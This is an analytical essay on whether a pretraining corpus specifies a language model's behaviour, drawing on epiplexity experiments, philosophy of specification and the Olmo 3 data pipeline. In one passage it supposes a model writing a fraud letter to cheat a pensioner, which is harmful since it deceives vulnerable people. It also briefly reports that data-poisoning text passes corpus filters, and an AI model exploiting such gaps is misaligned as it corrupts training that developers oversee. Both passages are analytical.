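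Both programs started with some built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, a network laid out like the 19-by-19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, but it kept the rules and the grid, limited the length of games, and scaled its random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. Both used a form of tree search that earlier researchers had developed for Go. The built-in knowledge did not include what a knight is worth or how to open a game.

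### Why a limit on computation changes the verdict

Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero gained almost no information from playing 44 million games of chess against itself, because a short program can reproduce its weights. The same is true of Shannon's measure of information, because no deterministic procedure can raise the entropy of its input.

Both verdicts are mathematically correct, but they assume unlimited time. DeepMind generated AlphaZero's chess games on 5,000 specialised processors over nine hours, or 45,000 processor-hours. A person who has the program but lacks the computing power to run it doesn't have a strong chess player. Finzi and colleagues argue that for anyone with limited computation, the description of an algorithm and the result of running it are different things.

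Some computations add almost nothing, even for a limited observer. Suppose someone shifts every letter of a text one place along the alphabet. A reader can shift the letters back and use the same model of English, so the altered text requires only one extra instruction. Finzi and colleagues state that if a short, fast program can undo a reversible transformation, the total information in the data (epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy) grows by at most about the length of that program. Computation can add more only when no such program exists.

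It is hard to compute a cryptographic generator's seed from its output, but the generator adds only noise, whereas the strategy in AlphaZero's weights is structure. An elementary cellular automaton, a much simpler program, can produce either noise or structure, depending on the eight bits that define its rule.

### Three rules of eight bits each

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule can be written as eight binary digits, one for each combination. Rules are numbered from 0 to 255 by reading those digits as a binary number.

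Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells at random and applied one rule to each row 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using datasets of 100 million tokens each. They estimated how much structure the models absorbed and how much stayed unpredictable.

| Rule | Next value of a cell | Structure absorbed | Left unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Little | Little |
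| 30 | Its left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Almost none | Nearly everything |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Much | A moderate amount |

Rule 15 shifts the row one place and inverts it at each step. After 48 steps the inversions cancel, so the final row is the first one shifted by 48 places (if the ends of the row are joined). The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. The loss didn't fall at all with rule 30, but it kept falling slowly with rule 54. Rule 54's rows contain small patterns that travel and collide, and a model can learn to recognise them.

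The three rules have equally short descriptions and take the same amount of work to apply. The length of the program that made the data therefore does not indicate how much a network will learn from the data.

The results depend on the learner as well as on the amount of computation. Applying rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 small steps, which a cheap computer does in an instant. The strict definition of epiplexity considers every program that fits the time limit, including a few lines of code that would predict all three datasets perfectly. Under that definition, all three datasets would score close to zero for both structure and noise. The high scores arise because Finzi and colleagues searched only among trained networks, and training did not produce an equivalent of that short program.

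A further experiment with rule 54 compared models that had to give the final row directly with models that could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models predicted better and absorbed more structure as training grew. Above a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly overtook them, and the measured structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a list of travelling patterns. They infer this from the loss curves and code lengths rather than from inspecting the networks.

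### Inferences the generator never made

Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the culprit near the end. He argues that a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The novelist didn't need to solve the case, and may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. In practice a model could also do fairly well by knowing that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect, so one correct name would be little evidence that it had solved the case. Even so, the reader has to infer something that the writer already knows.

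Two experiments reproduce it with data whose origin is fully known. In both, a program generates a random input, computes a result from it, hides part of the input and prints the rest with the result.

The first experiment used rows of 32 cells and four steps of rule 30, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. If one cell is hidden, two starting rows remain possible. The network can only give even odds on the first output cell where their outputs differ, so that cell adds one bit of loss. It also reveals the real starting row, so the rest of the output adds no further loss. With h cells hidden, the minimum loss is h bits, and the trained networks reached it for small h. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were in effect checking all 2^h possible rows against the output (1,024 rows for ten hidden cells). The generator only applies the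 rule and deletes some cells. The measured epiplexity rose as the networks had to infer more.

Undoing rule 30 was meant to be hard, so the other experiment used an inference that is easy to learn. The program made a random table of the probability that each of eight symbols follows each of the others. It then printed a copy of the table with the entries for h symbols missing, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. A network can look up the entries that remain, but it has to estimate the missing ones by counting what followed those symbols earlier in the sequence.

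Lookup was enough when the whole table was visible, and counting was enough when all of it was hidden. When only part was hidden, the networks learned to do both, and their final loss matched the theoretical best for combining the two methods. Epiplexity was higher with part of the table hidden than with all or none of it hidden. Generating the data never involved counting, because the generator had access to the full table.

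A good predictor can therefore need more structure than the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much more. The estimate of playing strength in Karvonen's chess network may be a natural example, since the players did not need to make such an estimate to play.

### What this means for text

Readers of a text often have less information than its author had. A reporter knows the result of the election before writing the first line, and the author of a mathematics problem may have started from the answer. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a text containing two prime numbers and their product. The product is easy to predict if the primes come first, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it, which can be extremely hard. A network that learns to make such inferences from left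 to right contains procedures that the text's writers may never have carried out. Some of the structure in a language model's weights could consist of such procedures, but none of these experiments measures how much.

Computation can't replace the corpus, however. AlphaZero could generate unlimited new games to learn from because the rules determined the result of each one. During pretraining, a language model has only a fixed text and no comparable way to check what it generates. It might work out a proof or a grammatical pattern that the text doesn't state, but no amount of computation will let it derive a missing independent fact of the kind in Dębowski's model, such as the name of a village baker in 1840.

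The complexity is in the data only for an observer with limited computation. Finzi and colleagues raise the possibility that a far simpler program could model natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics. If so, the Kolmogorov complexity of the corpus might be much smaller than its compressed size, just as AlphaZero's weights have a short description. The program would still need to pick out our history, and this particular selection of web pages, from everything else those laws allow, which could take a great many bits if physical events are partly random. Nobody could run such a simulation, so in practice the structure has to come from the text.

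### Preferences that come before the data

A corpus alone also can't determine how a learner should generalize beyond it. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) illustrates this with the English word "is". Speakers can say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A child who hears only correct sentences will never hear anything that contradicts the rule that "is" can always be shortened. Infinitely many grammars fit any set of sentences, so a learner needs some way to prefer one over another. The preferences a learner has before it sees any data are its inductive bias.

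Noam Chomsky argued in 1980 that children hear too little to learn a language from experience alone, and that its growth follows a course set by the genome. Hsu and colleagues reply that a general preference for short descriptions would be enough, given sufficient input. A grammar that allows "is" to be shortened everywhere is simpler to state than a stricter one, but it assigns probability to sentences that nobody says. With enough sentences, the stricter grammar saves more bits in describing the data than its extra rules add, so the learner prefers it. Their proofs concern an ideal learner that no computer can fully implement, and they acknowledge that for a real learner, the choice of description language is crucial to whether learning is practical.

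Designers set a language model's inductive bias mainly through its architecture and its optimiser, the procedure that turns each batch's loss into changes to the weights. The order in which the model predicts tokens also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one giving the moves followed by the final position and the other giving the position first. Both formats contain the same information, and a program free to rearrange the text would treat them alike, but a next-token predictor must process the tokens in the order given. The games were harder to predict with the position first, and networks trained that way absorbed more structure. After further training on new tasks, these networks did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side had the advantage. With small amounts of computation, the difference in absorbed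 structure disappeared.

Optimisers matter because many different settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews mathematical results on which of these settings training selects. For instance, if a straight line can separate two groups of points, infinitely many other lines usually can too. Gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps, approaches the line with the widest margin on both sides, although the loss formula has no term for the margin. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that designers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they lead to as well as for speed. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that financial forecasting networks trained with different optimisers had statistically indistinguishable errors on test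 data but had learned different functions.

### The claim that only the dataset matters

People who train large models often get the impression that the dataset matters more than the model's design. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker (2023) wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point when they train on the same dataset. For example, image generators with quite different designs end up producing the same images. Betker concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that everything else is a means of delivering computation efficiently. The post draws on many private training runs and includes no data, so nobody can check the observation directly.

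The claim is false if taken literally, because a learner that only counts digits or letters will never learn more from English prose than letter frequencies, however long it trains. The realistic question is how much the result depends on which well-performing design is used, and two recent studies tested this on language models.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved stages of training. For each one they plotted the loss on one body of text against the loss on another, or on the correct answers to test questions. The points for a given kind of model lie close to a curve of the form

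L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values that the model could reach, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. A better-trained model lies further down the same curve. Changing the training data moved the models to a clearly different curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had only a small effect, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes sequences in a different way. The size of the model and the settings of the optimiser made little or no difference. If two models have trained on the same text and reached the same loss, they should therefore perform about equally well elsewhere.

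This supports a weaker version of Betker's claim. The curves don't show how quickly a model improves, which depends heavily on its design. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four networks on one fixed collection of self-play games. Changing to a newer type of layer raised playing strength by over 600 Elo rating points, and having one network predict both moves and winners added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of games. Part of the second gain came from faster computation, which fits Betker's description of architecture as a means of delivering computation.

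Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, looked in finer detail at where models do well and badly. They asked whether the difference in loss between any two tokens d and d′ is the same in two models with weights θ and θ′:

L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

If one model's loss is 2 bits on an easy token and 5 on a hard one, the other's might be 2.3 and 5.3, higher by the same amount on every token. The researchers trained GPT-type models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimisers, giving each the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. For the smallest models, after 2,000 steps, the pattern of losses under every other optimiser matched the pattern under Adam, a standard optimiser, with a correlation measure above 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). Moderate changes to the architecture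 also preserved the pattern, but training on text from a different source could disrupt it.

The models agreed in this way even though their weights and internal activity were not very similar. The choice of optimiser can thus change the network without changing where it makes errors. Models with equal losses can also behave differently, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. Two models can agree on that token and disagree about all the alternatives. The measurements also average over batches of text, which can hide differences on single tokens, and they come from text similar to the training data. The financial networks show that equal average error does not guarantee the same function, though prices contain far less predictable structure than English.

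Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the architectures in common use may have very similar inductive biases, which would further limit Betker's conclusion. The data would then appear to determine everything because the designs hardly differed, much as diet would seem to explain all the differences in weight between identical twins.

### Whether models converge on the world

Betker describes convergence between models trained on the same dataset. If models trained on different datasets also converged, the cause might be the world those datasets describe rather than any single dataset. The idea that their internal representations do converge for this reason is called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

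Board games supply the clearest evidence. AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings and played them frequently in training, although it had never seen a human game. AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that professional Go players use. It can't have copied them, so the agreement must come from the game itself, in which some moves work better than others whoever is playing. The agreement was only partial, since AlphaGo Zero later preferred previously unknown corner sequences. It also learned ladders (long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board) only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

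The evidence for language models is much less clear. Changing the corpus changes how well a model predicts different kinds of text, so models trained on different corpora don't fully converge in their predictions. Their representations are harder to compare because networks can hold the same content in different forms. Karvonen's two chess networks, for example, both represented the board, but at different layers. Zhang and colleagues found low similarity between the internal states of models trained on the same text, but a comparison that matches raw internal numbers could miss content the models share.

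Even strong agreement between language models could have several causes. Large corpora overlap. C4 and FineWeb-Edu, two of the datasets that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used, both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so models trained on them may agree because their training data shares some pages. Corpora with no pages in common can still repeat the same popular mistake, and models trained on them would then agree about something false. In chess, the rules and the board provide a check that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. On most other subjects, agreement alone doesn't show whether the models' output matches the world or only the way people usually describe it.

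## What it takes for a body of text to be a specification

A corpus can supply most of the content of a language model's weights without specifying what the model should do. Game records supplied the content of Karvonen's chess network, but nobody uses those records to settle disputes during a game.

### Four marks of a specification

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical at the checkout, but they differ in what should change if a list and the basket disagree. If his wife wrote "butter" and he picked up margarine, he made the mistake and should swap it for butter. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses the story to explain direction of fit, which is whether the words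 must match the world or the world must match the words.

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, applies the same idea to programs. He holds that a text becomes a specification only when someone gives it authority over the program. His example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, which can be used in three ways without changing its wording. In a mathematics book it is only a definition. A programmer who adopts it as a specification will compare a program's output with it and repair the program if they disagree. If someone instead finds the program on a piece of paper, runs it on various numbers and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors, the definition serves as a theory of the program, and the theory has to change if an output disagrees.

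The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* calls this an idealisation. People revise specifications as well as systems, for instance when the system would cost too much or the document misstates what the client wanted. Until they revise a specification, though, they judge the system by it.

Only some people can give a text authority. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on speech acts, someone declares the liner QEII to be the *Noam Chomsky*. The ship keeps its old name because the speaker has no authority to change it.

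This report uses four marks of a specification. Two are direction of fit and authority. The other two come from people's need for a specification to judge a system.

1. Direction of fit: when the text and the system disagree, the error is the system's.
2. Authority: someone in a position to do so issued the text as a standard for this purpose, or adopted an existing text as one.
3. Independence: people can read the text, and check the system against it, without relying on the system to interpret it.
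4. Coverage: the text settles the cases that matter.

A text can have authority because someone adopts it, even for a use its author did not have in mind. If a shopper finds a stranger's list in a trolley and decides to buy everything on it, the list becomes a specification for that trip.

### Five test cases

| Text | Direction of fit | Authority | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
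| Statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most cases, with gaps left to courts |
| Case law | Yes, for lower courts | Yes, one decision at a time | Yes, though lawyers dispute what a case decided | New cases by analogy |
| Software test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the inputs tested |
| Newspaper's back issues | Only because editors enforce it | Only if an editor adopts them | Yes, but rejected stories are missing | Familiar kinds of story |
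| Genome | Disputed | No | Very little | Much of development, but not the environment's part |

Suppose a statute bans shops from selling alcohol to anyone under 18. If a shop sells wine to a 15-year-old, the shop is at fault, and nobody amends the statute to match the sale. The legislature passed the statute to set a standard for shops, and an inspector can read it without asking shopkeepers what they think it means. The statute may still leave open whether a rum-filled chocolate counts as alcohol.

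If a court decides that it does, the decision joins the case law, the body of past judgments that courts follow in countries such as England and the United States. A lower court that ignores a binding precedent makes an error, which an appeal court can correct. A higher court can also overrule the precedent, and then the earlier text no longer holds. Nobody planned the whole body of decisions, since each judge was settling one dispute. Case law resembles a corpus in this respect, and it is a good reason not to require a specification to have a single author. But each judge had authority to decide the dispute, and when two judgments conflict, the ranking of the courts determines which prevails.

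*Specifications* (2024), a paper on engineering systems that use language models, distinguishes a statement specification, such as a document setting out what a product must do, from a solution specification, such as a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A test suite is a solution specification. One for Turner's program might require the answer 6 for 12 and 18, 4 for 20 and 8, and 1 for 7 and 5. A program that stored these three answers and printed 0 for every other pair would pass, although by the definition it is wrong for almost every pair. Adding tests helps, but no finite list of examples rules out every program that fails on inputs outside the list.

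The newspaper example comes from *Social Control in the Newsroom* (Breed, 1955), which draws on interviews with some 120 newsmen, mostly in the north-eastern United States. Their papers had policies on matters such as politics and labour, but journalistic ethics prevented publishers from openly ordering anyone to slant a story, so nobody told new reporters what the policy was. None of the papers had a training programme for recruits, and the style books that some issued covered only literary style. Reporters said they learned the policy "by osmosis". They read their own paper every day and tended to model their stories on it. They did not conform simply because they agreed, since 42 of 72 held more liberal views than their publisher's policy.

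Authority over the reporter belonged to the editors, not to the back issues themselves. The editors exercised it by cutting passages and occasionally reprimanding the reporter, often indirectly. The boss disliked one reporter's series on discrimination against Jews at resort hotels, and it never ran. A recruit who read only the back issues would find no trace of that series, and so no direct evidence of where the limits were. An editor could turn the back issues into a specification by handing the recruit a stack of them and asking for more of the same, but the recruit would still have to work out which features to copy.

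It is harder to say whether a genome is a specification. Galton (1993), in *On the Notions of Specification and Implementation*, explored whether these software concepts could apply to other things, including morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes its form. The genome does much to determine that form, as a specification would. When a cell miscopies a gene, biologists count the copy as the error, so the gene seems to serve as a standard. But if a gene leaves an animal badly suited to its surroundings, selection removes the gene. Nobody issued the genome, and biologists can seldom work out an organism's form from the sequence alone. The genome also leaves some outcomes to the environment, such as the sex of many turtles, which depends on nest temperature.

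A program with no purpose lacks the authority a specification needs, because nobody has grounds for calling one of its results a mistake. Turner holds that computer programs must have purposes, but Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, disagrees. If Rapaport is right, a genome might be a program without a purpose, but it would still not be a specification in the sense used here.

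### What a pretraining corpus specifies

A corpus might specify a predictor of text, a set of skills or desirable conduct, and the marks give a different answer for each.

The training text meets all four marks as a specification of a predictor. When a model gives the next token a low probability, the training program changes the model, not the text. Developers adopted the corpus for this purpose, and anyone with a copy can measure a model's loss on it. The text also determines the best prediction at every position. If it contains "Rain fell all" three times, followed twice by "night" and once by "day", a predictor that sees only those three words does best by giving "night" a probability of 2/3 and "day" 1/3. This takes about 0.92 bits per prediction on average, and any other probabilities take more.

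A training corpus is a complete specification for predicting its own text, mistakes included. Where a writer misspelled "receive", the right answer is the misspelling. For any other sentence the specification is incomplete, like a test suite, because the corpus records no answer. The corpus is then only a sample of the kind of text that developers want to predict, and the learner's inductive bias has to extend that sample to the new sentence.

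Next-token training rewards skills indirectly. The loss formula doesn't include addition, but a corpus with many worked sums favours a model that can add, because the text after "347 + 285 =" is usually "632" and no model can store every possible sum. People still judge the model's addition by the rules of arithmetic, and the corpus is only evidence about those rules. If a web page has "347 + 285 = 622", the loss penalises the model for giving the correct answer, even though the error is in the page. The corpus therefore lacks the direction of fit that a specification needs. It partly meets the authority condition, because developers who add textbooks to improve a model's mathematics have adopted those books for that purpose, but they can't have done so for skills they did not anticipate.

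No one can read trillions of tokens and list the skills a model will acquire from them. Developers train the model and test it, much as Turner's finder ran the program on the piece of paper. Their account of its skills is a theory, though it may later become a specification. Suppose testers discover that a model translates Portuguese well, and its maker promises this to customers. From then on, a bad translation is the model's error, whereas before it would have been evidence against the testers' theory. Turner describes a similar shift in ordinary software projects, where developers form a theory of what the client wants, revise it until everyone agrees, and then treat it as the standard. He uses Wittgenstein's phrase to say that the theory has "hardened into a rule".

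A body of text covers some skills better than others. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* attributes this to the distribution of language, in which a few patterns are very common and many are rare. Almost any large sample includes the common patterns, so nobody has to define them. Developers don't know which rare patterns their sample missed, and they end up repairing failures one at a time.

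The corpus is weakest as a specification of conduct. It may contain both a page that warns pensioners about fraud and a letter a fraudster wrote to a pensioner. The loss treats the two alike, so the correct prediction after the first half of the fraudster's letter is the second half. If a model writes such a letter for someone who wants to cheat a pensioner, the output fits the corpus, but most people would call it a failure of the model.

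The corpus also includes statutes, professional codes and moral advice. Some of these had authority over the people they were meant for, but the training objective doesn't rank them above the fraudster's letter, and a corpus has nothing like the ranking of courts, so the ranking has to come from outside the text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that recent systems also depend on tens of thousands of people who rate the models' outputs. These raters do something like the work of Breed's editors, whose corrections conveyed what the back issues could not. A further problem is whether a learner could infer from the corpus what people actually want.

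### Two arguments from the same facts

Someone who thinks that language models have capability without specification can argue as follows.

1. A system's specification is what its designers state about what it should do.
2. The designers of a pretrained language model state only a loss, code and a data pipeline.
3. None of these describes the skills that the model acquires.
4. Therefore the model has skills that no specification describes.

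The case for an implicit specification starts from the sizes of the files.

1. The model's behaviour has a long description, and no short one that an observer with limited computation could use.
2. The code is too short to hold the long description.
3. The corpus supplies it.
4. Human-made material that fixes an outcome specifies that outcome.
5. Therefore the corpus specifies the model's behaviour.

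Supporters of implicit specification reject the premise that only designers' statements count. Case law supports their view, since no designer ever stated it as a whole. They can also question whether a data pipeline describes so little, because it points to particular texts. A building law may require wiring to meet an engineering institute's published standard, which then has legal force even though the law repeats none of it. Developers who point to a corpus may have stated its contents in the same way.

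The comparison is imperfect because lawmakers who cite a wiring standard adopt it as a rule for wiring, while developers who include a web page in pretraining adopt it only as text to predict. They use the page in the same way whatever its author was recommending, whether it gives safety advice or dangerous advice.

Supporters of capability without specification can accept that the behaviour has a long description and that the code couldn't hold it. They can object that computation and the learner's design also contribute, but the argument would still hold if the corpus supplied only most of the description. They mainly dispute the premise that human-made material specifies whatever it determines. A street plan that people drew up largely determines where a city's traffic jams form, but nobody thinks it specifies them, because the absence of a jam wouldn't be a malfunction.

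To exclude the street plan, the premise must also require that someone has adopted the material as a standard for the outcome. With this condition, the argument still shows that the corpus specifies a predictor. It does not apply to conduct at all, and it applies only partly to skills. Even where developers chose texts to teach a skill, the test of a correct sum or a working program lies outside the corpus.

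Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "specification". Without it, both sides could distinguish the material that determines an outcome from the standards by which people judge that outcome. They could then agree that a language model's skills depend on a very large amount of material of the first kind, that people wrote it, and that nobody issued most of it as a standard for those skills. The measurements of code, text and weights fit this description whether or not the material is called a specification.

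Changing the words doesn't settle all of the disagreement. The fraudster's letter shows that developers can't tell whether an output is acceptable by comparing it with the corpus, so the corpus is not a standard for conduct. But something has to determine a model's skills, and developers can't discard the text and still produce those skills. DeepMind trained systems to play Go and chess without records of human games, but the rules determined who had won, and they were a specification in the fullest sense.

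### The dataset as source code

The best-known form of the implicit-specification view is Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0", which treats the dataset as source code. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy restates the underlying idea that people write Software 1.0 by hand, while in Software 2.0 they specify an objective, such as accuracy at classifying images, and gradient descent searches for a neural network that does well on it. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of notes on one of his lectures, describes a new division of labour in which some programmers label data and others maintain the data tools. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, a summary of another talk, describes developers moving from writing explicit algorithms to curating large, varied and clean datasets.

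The comparison is natural for labelled data. Suppose a network that reads postcodes keeps misreading sevens written with a crossbar. Engineers collect pictures of these sevens, label each one "7" and retrain the network. They have fixed a bug by editing the dataset, in which each label specifies the correct output.

Pretraining text fits the comparison less well. Someone who posts about tractor repairs on a forum is not stating what a language model should output. A programmer can also usually trace a fault to particular lines of source code, whereas it is hard to tell which pages of a corpus led to a given answer. A deeper difficulty is that source code is not normally the specification of a program's behaviour, so even if a corpus is source code, the specification may still be missing. In Turner's example, the programmer checks the code against the definition of the greatest common divisor.

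A defender of Software 2.0 can answer some of these objections. Programmers who import a software library make thousands of lines part of their program that other people wrote for other uses, often without reading them. The difference between code and specification also depends on the level of description. The encyclopedia's entry on computer science cites Duncan's point that a program is a specification for the machine that runs it, because a machine that departs from the program has malfunctioned. Likewise, a corpus could specify a predictor while some other standard governs what the predictor is for. Betker goes further and claims that names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets, not weights.

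The library comparison resolves the complaint about authorship but not the one about tracing faults. A programmer can normally test a library against a description of what it does, whereas a web page comes with no description of what it will contribute to a model. Duncan's point is sound, but it makes the corpus the standard only for prediction, and someone still has to decide what good predictions should achieve.

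Karpathy has more recently moved away from the idea that the dataset does all the specifying. He writes that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, and Software 2.0 what they can verify. A system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. Without such a check, he thinks, the skill has to come from generalisation or from weaker means such as imitation. An automatic check is still what *Specifications* calls a solution specification, because its designers state what counts as success and leave the method open. Defining success may itself be difficult, and O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* suggests that verification could turn out to be harder than training the models.

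### Language models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail, and they regard a large model as a similarly lossy summary of its corpus. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's outputs. They consider the training algorithms powerful but relatively simple, and not the main reason for the models' success.

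Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, explains that a cultural technology, such as printing, changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. He calls language models a new form of information retrieval. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the same work, compares them to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies.

This view supports the claim that the content of the models comes from people, but it does not make the corpus a specification. A summary has the same direction of fit as the detective's list because it has to match what it summarises, so on this view the model corresponds to the list and the corpus to the basket. A mismatch is then the model's error, but it would also be the model's error if the corpus were a specification. Direction of fit therefore can't determine whether the model summarises the corpus or is specified by it.

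A thermometer has the same ambiguity. If it reads 20 degrees in a 15-degree room, it is wrong, but the room does not specify the thermometer. Its maker specified it by requiring it to match the temperature of whatever room it is in. The loss formula is a similar requirement, and the corpus is what the model has to match. Someone who prefers to speak of capability without specification can reasonably and accurately say that even the predictor has a one-line specification, with the corpus as its subject. Others can reply, also accurately, that this line does not determine what the model should predict until someone names the corpus.

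One objection to the cultural-technology view is that models can acquire abilities that were not in their data, whereas a summary contains only what was in its subject. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on data with hidden inputs, and the networks learned to make inferences that the program generating the data never made. Karpathy observes that models improve quickly at tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming, and may surpass the best experts. If a model finds a method by trial and error against such a check, that method is not a summary of anyone's writing.

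Farrell and colleagues partly answer this by comparing large models with markets. A price depends on what individual traders know, but no single trader could have worked it out. They hold that large models likewise reorganise and transform the information they summarise, and can reveal patterns that no individual had noticed, so their view is compatible with new results. This answer works well for pretraining, where nearly all the information comes from text. It works less well for practice against an automatic check, where much of the new information comes from the results of the attempts, as it did in AlphaZero's games. People design the check, but they don't need to know any of the methods that pass it.

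Because training reproduces the probabilities of text on average, they also expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the corpus and least accurate in rare or new ones. A written definition, by contrast, applies equally to common and new cases. For example, the definition of the greatest common divisor covers a pair of numbers that nobody has ever typed just as it covers 12 and 18.

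## Who shapes the corpus, and how much their choices decide

Developers choose the corpus, and the corpus accounts for most of what a language model learns. Their choice might therefore serve partly as a specification, even if nobody wrote the text as a standard for the model. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI started with about 250 billion web documents and trained on roughly one in eighty of them. Rules and a few small programs made nearly all of those selections, so it isn't obvious how much any person decided.

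### Writers, curators, annotators and models

| Contributor | What they intended | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | To inform, persuade, amuse or sell to other people | The content of a document, and sometimes whether crawlers may copy it |
| Curators | To train a capable model | The sources, the filtering rules and the proportions of the mix |
| Annotators | To label examples as their instructions require | The examples from which classifiers learn |
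| Models | Nothing beyond the prompts that curators wrote | Scores and labels for documents, and the wording of rewritten text |

Writers lose most of their control once a page is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its crawler for academic PDFs identified itself to each site, followed the site's instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. A publisher could therefore keep a paper out of that collection, but could not control what a model would learn from a paper that was included.

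The writer's purpose did matter at one point, when the institute removed private information by asking whether people normally publish each type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the conference paper was meant for strangers to read. Human annotators helped decide which types to exclude. Two of Google's Gemma models then sorted the PDFs, and the resulting rules removed 4.9% of those remaining at that stage.

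A little web text is now aimed at machines. Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports one such page in a search of more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed. Published poisoning attacks, which plant text to corrupt a model, passed at rates close to those of clean text.

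Models now also do much of the annotators' work. The institute used a small classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics. Meta's Llama provided training labels for the classifier, and two OpenAI models labeled about 507,000 further examples. The classifier matched the reference labels on about 76% of 20,000 held-out pages.

### From the crawl to the training mix

Olmo 3's web text came from 104 Common Crawl archives, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2024. The institute stripped the page code to leave plain text, then reduced the collection in stages.

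| Stage | What it removed | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | Spam, fragments, lists of numbers, text not in English | 38.7 billion | 15.3% |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
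| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate inside documents, 14% of the text | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Sampling by topic and quality | Low-scoring pages and part of the rest | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The rules in the second row are simple. Limits on length removed 40% of all documents, and limits on symbols removed another 22%. One rule deleted lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". Another discarded a document if it had fewer than five sentences, or if at least a fifth of its sentences looked suspicious, for example by having too many capitalised words. This stage cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or a dollar for every 22 million documents.

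Finding near-duplicates takes more work. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the sets of runs, A and B, from two documents:

J(A, B) = (runs in both) / (runs in either)

If two pages share 90 runs and each has 10 of its own, J is 90/110, or 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so the pages would count as copies. Comparing every pair of 12.8 billion documents is impractical, so the institute used MinHash to find likely matches and then checked those more carefully. It kept the most recently crawled version from each group.

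The model missed less writing than the 1.2% survival rate suggests, because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly and two-thirds of the documents that passed the rules were exact copies of others. Removing copies is still a choice about content, because it changes how often a passage appears in the training text. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that pages with many copies tend to be better than average. They removed the copies anyway, losing that sign of quality, so that they could decide which text to repeat.

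The selected web pages supply 4.51 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, or 76%. Academic PDFs make up 13.6%, program code 6.9% and web pages on mathematics 2.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks provide 0.04%.

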